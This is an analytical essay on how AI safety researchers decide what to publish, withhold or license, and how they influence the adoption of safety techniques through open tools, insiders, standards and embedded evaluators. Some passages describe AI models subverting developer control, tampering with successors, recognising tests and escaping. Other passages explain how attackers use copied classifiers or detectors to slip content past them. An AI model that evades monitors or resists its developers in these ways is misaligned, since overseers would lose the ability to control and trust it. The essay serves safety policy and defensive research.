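The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. With half credit for partly correct answers, its predictions up to 2024 scored 75 per cent on products, adoption and company behaviour and 38 per cent on geopolitics. These categories contain only ten and four predictions respectively, and the grades are the report's own, but the difference suggests that the group should be less confident in predicting what regulators will do than what developers will do.

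Many of the wrong predictions came true later than expected, and others identified the right trend but the wrong company. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. The group could therefore set two deadlines for each event and predict whether any company of a certain kind will adopt the probe, rather than whether a particular company will.

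In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend, but the median of the whole panel was much more accurate than a typical individual. Several members of the group should therefore make separate estimates, starting from any trend they can find, and take the median before they discuss their reasons.

### Friendly users and missing actors

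Good intentions make it harder to map stakeholders. Many of the researchers Do and colleagues interviewed assumed that work meant to benefit society was unlikely to harm it. One said that worrying about negative consequences made little sense because her research was designed to reduce an existing problem. Any safety researcher could say the same, and this reasoning leads to a map that contains only the people they hoped to help. To correct for this, the group could ask someone who opposes the project to fill in a row, or start with the actor it would least like to see using the probe.

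Stakeholder maps should also include roles that nobody fills yet, because a map that is complete when researchers draw it can still omit the actor that later matters most. In 2017, when the first major RLHF paper appeared, ChatGPT did not exist and China's rules on generative AI were six years away. A careful researcher could not have listed either by name, but she could have included a company that sells a general-purpose assistant and a government that regulates what such assistants say. More governments may soon fill the second role, since Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention in language models, or attempts to build politically aligned ones, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

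### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and institutions depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. RLHF followed this pattern closely. A few researchers could have shelved it in 2017, when even people close to the work seem to have underestimated its commercial value. Once that value was obvious, no small group could have withdrawn it.

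The dilemma is less severe for a filter or system prompt, which a company can quickly withdraw if it turns out to be bad, than for model weights, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded them. Even at the start, researchers can work out many of a technique's other uses on paper, though they may not be able to say who will adopt them.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can later correct, since their decisions will often be wrong. The university group could therefore describe the probe to a few developers and learn who is interested before it releases any code. Its influence will fall sharply once the code is public, so it should finish its stakeholder map and first forecast before then.

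## Deciding what to publish and on what terms

A group that has forecast how others might use its technique then has to decide how much of it to release. A safety technique usually includes a paper, code, training data, trained weights, and settings such as the threshold at which a classifier blocks a message. The group can release each part at a different time and to different people.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs from part to part. A paper is most useful to highly skilled groups, which can write their own code from it. Code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help anyone who can't afford the training. For a safety classifier, the parts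 might divide like this:

| Part | Legitimate user who needs it | Harmful user who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | a developer with its own engineers | a well-staffed company that censors its chatbot |
| Code | a university group or small developer | a censor with few engineers |
| Training data | an auditor checking what the classifier forbids | someone who wants the dangerous material in it |
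| Trained weights | a firm that can't afford to train its own | an attacker who wants to rehearse on a copy |
| Thresholds | a researcher repeating the experiment | an attacker who has the weights and wants to know which messages would pass |

What to publish, and on what terms, depends on the technique. For example, publishing the weights of an activation probe for a closed model would help almost nobody, including attackers.

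### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe later examined whether those arguments apply to AI.

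Publication does little harm if attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or hear it from each other, if they don't read research, or if they would need a lot of money and further knowledge to use it. It does more harm when defensive knowledge is easy to use offensively, as when people can learn from a detector's design how to evade detection.

Publication helps defenders most if they wouldn't otherwise have known about the problem and can use what they learn. Its benefits are also greater if it brings many more people to work on a remedy, and if an effective remedy exists that is easy to distribute.

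Software flaws are often easy to fix, because the maker can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often closer to the lock case, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from tending to trust a familiar voice.

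One framework for assessing how publishing AI research affects misuse supports the tentative conclusion that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. The framework leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so a finding that publication would increase misuse isn't enough to justify secrecy.

The table shows the framework applied to a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons, and to an interpretability method. For the classifier, the attacker is someone trying to get past it. The main worry with the interpretability method is a developer who uses it to build more capable models without enough care. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their factors can cover careless users as well as malicious ones.

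| Factor | Weapons classifier | Interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Would harmful users get it anyway? | partly, by testing messages on the live system, where the developer may notice | often, because large developers have their own researchers |
| Could they use it? | easily with the weights and thresholds, less so with the paper | only after much more engineering |
| Does protective knowledge help them? | yes, it shows what to avoid | yes, understanding a model helps to improve it |
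| Would defenders get it anyway? | large developers might, small firms wouldn't | outside safety researchers often wouldn't |
| Who else would work on defences? | independent testers | academics and students |
| Is there an effective remedy? | retraining on new attacks, though some will still succeed | better oversight, if the method is good enough |
| Can the remedy spread? | at once on the developer's servers, slowly among downloaded copies | through shared software |

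For the classifier, this favours publishing the paper but withholding the weights and thresholds of the version in use. Some evidence for this comes from Grover, a 2019 model that generated fake news for research. When its developers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of a detector could do the same filtering.

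The result is different if the harmful user is a censor. A classifier trained to recognise weapons chemistry is no use for blocking political speech, so its weights would help a censor less than the method in the paper. The exception is a classifier that accepts any written policy, because a censor with little skill would need only its weights. Defenders are also in a weaker position, because a chatbot's users can't patch a filter that its owner wants.

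Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a conference or a large company that sets rules for many papers, because otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. But a single group can't decide for the others, so to know what withholding its own work would achieve, it has to estimate how soon someone else would publish, as in the calculation for RLHF.

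### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI alignment since about 2003, went much further than OpenAI later did with GPT-2. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to the dangers of openness that its reporters had seen.

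MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains the main worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, so that users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer without making them faster, and MIRI would want to spread any alignment insights like that widely. Probability theory alone couldn't classify pictures, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which kind of insight it would find, and thought it might take years to find out.

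MIRI's policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might have dangerous uses, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, though MIRI gave no measure of whether their work improved. MIRI also wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who it thought would gain little from them.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the non-public research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Secrecy may have played no part in the failure, but it left outsiders unable to help answer that question or learn which approaches to avoid. Most of MIRI's other research was still closed by default, though it published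 some theoretical work, including a new framework for thinking about agency.

MIRI's new chief executive then wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, which requires persuading the public. The old policy still affects how people see the organisation. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone asked for more detail about past projects, including a rough description of any that were too dangerous to explain. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason it didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. Even so, donors find it harder to judge an organisation when they can't read its main results.

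### Publishing interpretability research

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed being more selective about publishing work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. They thought publication was good by default because it brings in newcomers and academics, lets others build on a result, and makes researchers check their work more carefully. But they worried that understanding a network could also show people how to improve it.

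There was some evidence that interpretability research can help people build more capable models. Two papers on more capable model designs had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Guest and colleagues quote one group of researchers who wrote that their work on handling longer texts "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues still expect such effects to be small, because so many people are trying to improve models directly. In the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan also doubts that H3, the model design that helped to prompt his post with Hobbhahn, should change anyone's mind much, since attempts to build extra structure into neural networks rarely last.

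Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that researchers share work that could greatly advance capabilities with a few trusted people first, and publish the rest widely. They considered probes fairly safe, but thought fundamental insights into how networks function were riskier. They also warned that a record of harmless papers doesn't show that a major discovery would be harmless, because most findings have little effect and a few have an enormous one. Early interpretability tools may have done little for capabilities only because they weren't very good.

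One strong objection in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* is that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so an openly published result should speed up interpretability proportionally more. Another commenter replied that the two can't be separated, because anyone who understood a network well enough to align it would also know how to improve it.

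A further argument in the same discussion is that if interpretability depends on good software, the tools need thousands of users who complain, fix errors and add features. If it depends on one brilliant insight, a small group could keep it secret and lose little. The commenter who argued this would accept capabilities arriving six months early in five years' time in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. That is a large concession, since even the most extreme estimate for RLHF is 148 days. No published interpretability work seems to have sped up capabilities by anything like six months, so the argument for openness looks stronger than it needed to be. It would be weaker for a discovery that could immediately make training much cheaper.

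Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal was advice to individual researchers, and withheld papers leave no public trace, so it is hard to tell how many people followed it. Some of the people they consulted thought publication was the wrong stage to intervene. Stephen Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that choosing what to work on mattered more than choosing whom to share it with, and that newcomers worried far too much about both.

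### Safety research kept inside companies

*On closed-door AI safety research* describes several less admirable reasons companies may have for secrecy. A company could gain customers by being the only one with a reliable method, or get ahead of its competitors before a stricter law arrives. It might also hide a safeguard that it considers too expensive, since publishing it would invite people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

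The essay is openly speculative about motives and accepts that lack of time probably explains most unpublished work. Its evidence mixes press reports and personal accounts. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that the company left most of its safety work unpublished, while a current researcher said that it published most of its work relevant to extinction risk. Another former employee had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish, but that writing papers took time from other work.

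These accounts don't show how much important safety research remains hidden. Anthropic and Google have published detailed papers on their classifiers and probes, which competitors can copy. But when a company keeps a useful safeguard secret, other developers may release models that the safeguard would have made safer, and outside researchers may waste months on a problem the company has already solved. One possible benefit, mentioned in the essay, is that less careful companies have to build their own safety teams.

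One remedy is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies can share findings without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a Forum agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Based on its public description, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for reducing those dangers, so a company could warn its competitors about a problem without sharing the solution.

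Ball and Hackemann want more openness for a different reason. They fear that alignment methods will help censors, but still want researchers to develop them. They point to reported suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing safeguards, and argue that alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision. They propose that companies release their alignment policies, methods and datasets, at least to independent auditors, so that someone can check what a model has been trained to say or suppress. No auditor could enforce this against a hostile state, so they also call for tests of political bias and suppression that work without the developer's help.

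A company can disclose what a safety technique is used for while keeping some technical details secret. For example, it could publish the list of subjects that its classifier blocks but keep the weights private. The list would help users and auditors much more than it would help someone trying to evade the classifier. If the company instead publishes the method and hides the list, the public can learn how the classifier works but not what it is used to block.

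### Delay, private sharing and access on application

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over several months. Before it had finished, two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. Their success proves that some outsiders could reproduce the model, but not that most people who wanted to write fake reviews could have. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a decision about publication should take account of all likely wrongdoers, including the less capable ones.

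One of the students also pointed out that delays in computer security often last only about a month. The software maker uses that month to write a patch. Delaying publication of a safety technique is likewise most useful when someone has a specific task to finish in that time, such as retraining a classifier. Otherwise, the delay may only postpone the harm.

Researchers can share a technique privately with developers instead of publishing it. Guest and colleagues suggest this for findings that could speed up dangerous capabilities, with a government AI safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum passing them on. They also say that private sharing will often be inappropriate, because fewer people can check the result or build on it. It offers no protection if the developer itself might misuse the technique. For example, publishing a method for steering a chatbot's opinions could be safer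 than sending it privately to a company whose owner wants to use it, because outsiders could then learn to recognise its effects.

Giving access only to approved applicants is a compromise between open release and withholding. The Grover team published its code and let researchers request the larger model's weights by email, then released the weights to everyone several months later. Someone has to judge the applications, and a well-known university will probably get approval more easily than a small firm or an activist in exile. The restriction also stops working if any recipient leaks the files.

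### Licences that forbid certain uses

A licence can make a technique available for anyone to download while forbidding particular uses. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under licences of this kind, which require users to pass the restrictions on to anyone who receives a modified version. Meta's Llama models come with a policy that bans military use, among other things.

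To enforce such a ban, the owner has to discover the violation, identify the user and persuade a court with power over that user to act, which can be difficult. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool on one of Meta's early Llama models. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised, but it couldn't take back weights the researchers already had. The same month, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use Llama, so the restriction also depended on what the owner was willing to permit.

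A licence's failure to restrain one foreign army is poor evidence of how well licences restrain companies. A bank's lawyers would probably refuse to approve software whose licence forbade the bank's intended use, and nobody outside the bank would hear about it. Licences should therefore work best on businesses with assets and a reputation to protect. A licence that banned political censorship would have little effect on a chatbot provider whose government had ordered the censorship.

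### When withholding fails

Withholding a result achieves least when other groups are close to reaching it. The developers of a new policy-reading classifier can't keep the idea from a censor who can already download OpenAI's version. Withholding also does little against a harmful user with ample resources. Ball and Hackemann note that states can pay for a lot of computing power and recruit excellent engineers, so a missing code library would at most delay them.

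Secrecy can even make things worse if it mainly keeps a technique from careful developers. Suppose Google had kept its probe designs private. Another company that wanted to catch cyberattacks in long prompts might have used an older design that missed nearly all of them, and the secrecy would not have hindered the attackers. A group considering secrecy should therefore name the people it expects to stop and check that they are more numerous or more dangerous than the people publication would help.

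Withholding a working jailbreak seems right. Anthropic's testers needed a huge number of attempts to find one serious vulnerability in its latest classifiers. If the exact prompt were public, anyone could paste it into the chatbot, even without the skill or patience needed to find it. Few attackers would have found it themselves, and Anthropic can repair the classifier on its own servers without warning the public first. Other developers could use a private description of the weakness to protect their models. After the repair, Anthropic could publish the general method so that researchers can test other systems. The exact prompt should stay private for longer if it also works on open models, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

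## Influencing how a published technique is used

Once a technique is public, its developers can't choose who uses it, but they still have some influence over how people use it. They can build a tool that makes the intended use easier than the alternatives, work inside a company that might adopt the technique, or help write rules that require it. They can also check on companies that claim to use it, and put pressure on their own employers.

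### Open tools

Anyone who wants to use a method published only as a paper has to rebuild it, and many will leave out the difficult parts. If the method's developers also release free, well-maintained software, their version becomes the easiest to use, and outsiders can rerun tests that companies report.

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, a free framework for writing and running evaluations. METR later switched from its own software to Inspect, and used it for its January 2026 measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates part of the tester's job. One language model invents a situation and plays the users and tools in it, while another scores the tested model's behavior, for example whether it deceived anyone. The Institute used an early version of Petri when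 it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR's switch is good evidence that an open tool can change how people test models, because an independent group doesn't lightly give up its own software. But it isn't evidence that the tests changed what a developer released. Toolmakers have little control over later uses. Petri takes instructions in ordinary language, so a ministry could have it ask about a banned protest and score the answers for loyalty without altering the program. A developer who knows which public tests to expect can also train a model to pass them.

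### A few people inside a company

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines an AI company that is in a hurry and doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI seriously, but employs about ten people who do. Staff can start projects without much permission. The ten have little political capital, so their measures must use little computing power and create hardly any work for others. Managers should find it easier to leave the group alone than to fire its members. Within those limits, the group could install safeguards, gather evidence of danger, or do alignment research that other companies can use. Outsiders can help by preparing techniques that fit these limits.

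Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, contrasts this company with one that wants a less than 1 per cent chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use. He thinks competition makes such caution unlikely.

Some readers thought even the modest version was too hopeful. One, who cited experience at Google, said that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, since the ten would at least have to pester colleagues for information. Shlegeris had allowed the ten, who were 1 per cent of the company's thousand researchers, 3 per cent of its computing power. The reader expected more like 0.3 per cent, because a company gives less to work it doesn't value, but thought that useful safety work was possible even with that. Both sides thought it feasible to check logs of the company's own use of its models after the fact.

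By 2026 Shlegeris had become less keen on the idea. In Redwood Research's essay on safety budgets, he writes that he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to accept larger costs. He worries that practising seeing things from the company's point of view had led him to think more about what people with little influence can do and less about how to cause major changes. He still thinks it reasonably likely that a few insiders with cheap techniques will be an important source of risk reduction. A reader of the later essay raised another problem, which is that monitoring software can itself have security flaws that models are getting better at exploiting.

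Google's probes are the best-documented success of this kind of work, although Google was a much more willing employer than the one Shlegeris imagined. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that Google's product teams could train and run, and those teams put probes into Gemini. The researchers also built on work published by Anthropic, including one of the older designs they tested and research on cascades that begin with a probe. They then wrote up their experience as a case study for other developers. A small team can therefore influence companies where it has no staff, if its employer lets it publish. The deployment shows that the research changed a product, but there are no public figures on how many attacks the probes have prevented.

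### Standards, contracts and laws

A standard or law can reach companies that have no sympathetic insiders. The clearest example of a safety proposal becoming part of standards and law is the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds, though it was a policy design and not an experimental result. Different people advanced it at each stage. METR and Anthropic started it, and the British and South Korean governments promoted it as hosts of the Seoul summit. Academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. In California, state senator Scott Wiener drew on recommendations from an expert group that the governor had convened.

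The people who spread the idea also changed it, above all by weakening the duty to stop. A researcher who stops being involved after publication has no say in which parts get dropped, so it is worth deciding early which part is essential and telling each drafter why it can't be left out.

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum publishes. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Evaluators can set such a standard quickly because it needs no legislation. But AEF-1 can't force a developer to grant the conditions it sets, and a developer that dislikes them can look for a less demanding evaluator.

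Procurement is quick too, since an agency can add a requirement to its next contract. The agency then also chooses what the technique is used to achieve, as the US government did with its order against "woke AI".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside checking used to be informal, but by 2025 it was more extensive. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a passage in which METR describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "some informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". For METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

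Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model isn't enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that a test of the final version couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

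In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but the two companies have since delivered rather different things.

Anthropic was the first to start, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received company laptops and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with only METR at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

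OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's team also has six people, so its terms are easy to compare with METR's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | a list of approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
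| Using what staff say | no special restriction announced | only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Announced limits on publication | redaction of narrow categories, such as customer data | redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project that will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether the behaviour occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

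Transluce has a narrower job, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can read models' raw reasoning and isn't taking payment from OpenAI. It can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It will publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should show readers what it couldn't examine.

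Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the internal messages in which staff discuss problems with each other. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has agreed with Transluce to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027, so it could still come closer to meeting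 the pledge.

Anthropic's more generous arrangement soon ran into a different difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of this acceleration. If so, the rate without AI would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier one.

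Readers can't check either estimate. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered.

The chair of a House of Commons committee, Liam Byrne, asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the missing material could help other developers go faster. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make its work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy within a week. He argued that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason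 to keep it from a parliamentary committee, which seems right, at least if the committee can keep the material confidential.

So far, embedded evaluation has given the public an important estimate it would not otherwise have had, and given legislators something specific to pursue. It hasn't yet shown that an evaluator's finding can stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

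Money and legal rights are the other weak points. METR is comparatively well funded, with commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. Smaller groups may depend on the companies they examine. None of these groups has a guaranteed right of access in Britain, where even the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that Byrne's committee wants a new regulator with powers to require independent verification and to pause dangerous training. Under such a law, a developer couldn't end an awkward inspection by declining to renew it.

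### Letters, resignations and dismissals

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make any evaluator's interviews less useful.

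Employees have the most power when many of them act together and the company can't replace them. The clearest example at an AI company came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as CEO. They weren't asking for more safety, but they got what they demanded within days.

Staff pressure at Google changed the company's conduct for several years but didn't stop the work that staff objected to. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But other contractors continued the project, and Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025.

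A single departure can be enough when the company can easily meet the demand. In 2024 a researcher who left OpenAI refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. After the press reported the terms of such agreements, the company released former employees from them. Amodei's call for a slower pace also came after researchers left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. The timing suggests they influenced him, although the summer's break-ins had given him other reasons.

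Most resignations have much less effect because few people hear why they happened. One participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's 2025 essay had talked to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution. Most hadn't criticised their employers directly, and had left mainly because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. The participant usually advised people not to leave a company with very few safety staff. That advice suits researchers who can still get safeguards installed much better than those whose managers keep blocking their projects. Before resigning, a researcher could find out whether colleagues would make the same demand, because a company can ignore one resignation far more easily than fifty.

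### Remedies against political repurposing

These measures do little when a government wants to use the technique for censorship. Ball and Hackemann want disclosure to auditors, independent tests of political bias, and researchers who are more aware of what their methods can do. They also want several competing providers, because fewer than ten companies worldwide supply the foundation models on which most chatbots depend.

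Requiring disclosure to auditors works when the company has to obey the auditor's government. The EU could demand the political rules behind a chatbot as a condition of selling it in Europe, but it couldn't make a foreign state reveal the rules for its domestic version. China already publishes its general requirements, so an audit there would mostly confirm that companies follow the law. The detailed list of what models must refuse is secret, and exposing it would be more useful.

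Independent testers need access to the model but not permission. Liu and colleagues' method of changing the country in a request could become a standard test, repeated on each new release. The weakness is that a government may be proud of the results rather than embarrassed by them. A public set of questions about suppressed events would also help the government's censors find answers they have failed to block. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing their method and overall scores but keeping some of the questions private.

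International law offers little enforcement. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the UN committee that monitors the treaty can't force even the countries that have ratified it to comply. Foreign customers have more leverage. A university or public broadcaster could refuse to buy a model that fails the test, which would matter to a company that wants to sell abroad. The company might respond by selling an uncensored version to foreigners and keeping the censored one at home.

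Having many providers protects users only if they answer to different authorities. China has hundreds of registered AI services, but they all work under the same rules. Open weights can help. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result for anyone to download. This gave people outside China a capable model without those restrictions, but it didn't help people who can't download it or who don't know that their usual chatbot is leaving something out.

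Nobody can enforce these remedies against a determined state within its own borders, but outsiders can make the censorship visible, stop it from spreading through exported models, and keep alternatives available. The remedies are much more effective against a private owner in a country with courts and competitors.

### Matching the means to the outcome

| Outcome feared | Most promising means | Who has to cooperate | What would show an effect |
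|---|---|---|---|
| Capability spillover | limits on the pace of development, backed by staff pressure or law | competing developers or their governments | a developer slows or delays something it could have done |
| Repurposing by a private owner | disclosure of the rules, independent tests, staff who object | courts, customers or employees | the owner publishes or withdraws a hidden instruction |
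| Repurposing by a state | tests from abroad, providers under other governments | foreign buyers and researchers | users can still reach a model without the restriction |
| Adoption in name | open tools, standards that specify the test, embedded evaluators | the developer, unless a law compels it | a bad result changes a decision |

Capability spillover is the hardest of these to influence after publication, because the technique works as its developers intended and companies profit from it. Researchers have the most influence earlier, when they choose a project. Guest and colleagues recommend that public-interest institutions concentrate on alignment work that reduces large-scale risks. After publication, only measures that limit the pace of AI development are likely to help. Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, according to White's letter, and a regulator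 could enforce one only with measurements like METR's.

A researcher can start addressing adoption in name by herself. She can release her test as open software, specify the attacks and false alarms it must include, and offer to run it for a buyer. If a developer then claims to use her technique but won't let anyone repeat the test, she can take a specific request to the developer's staff, evaluators and regulator.
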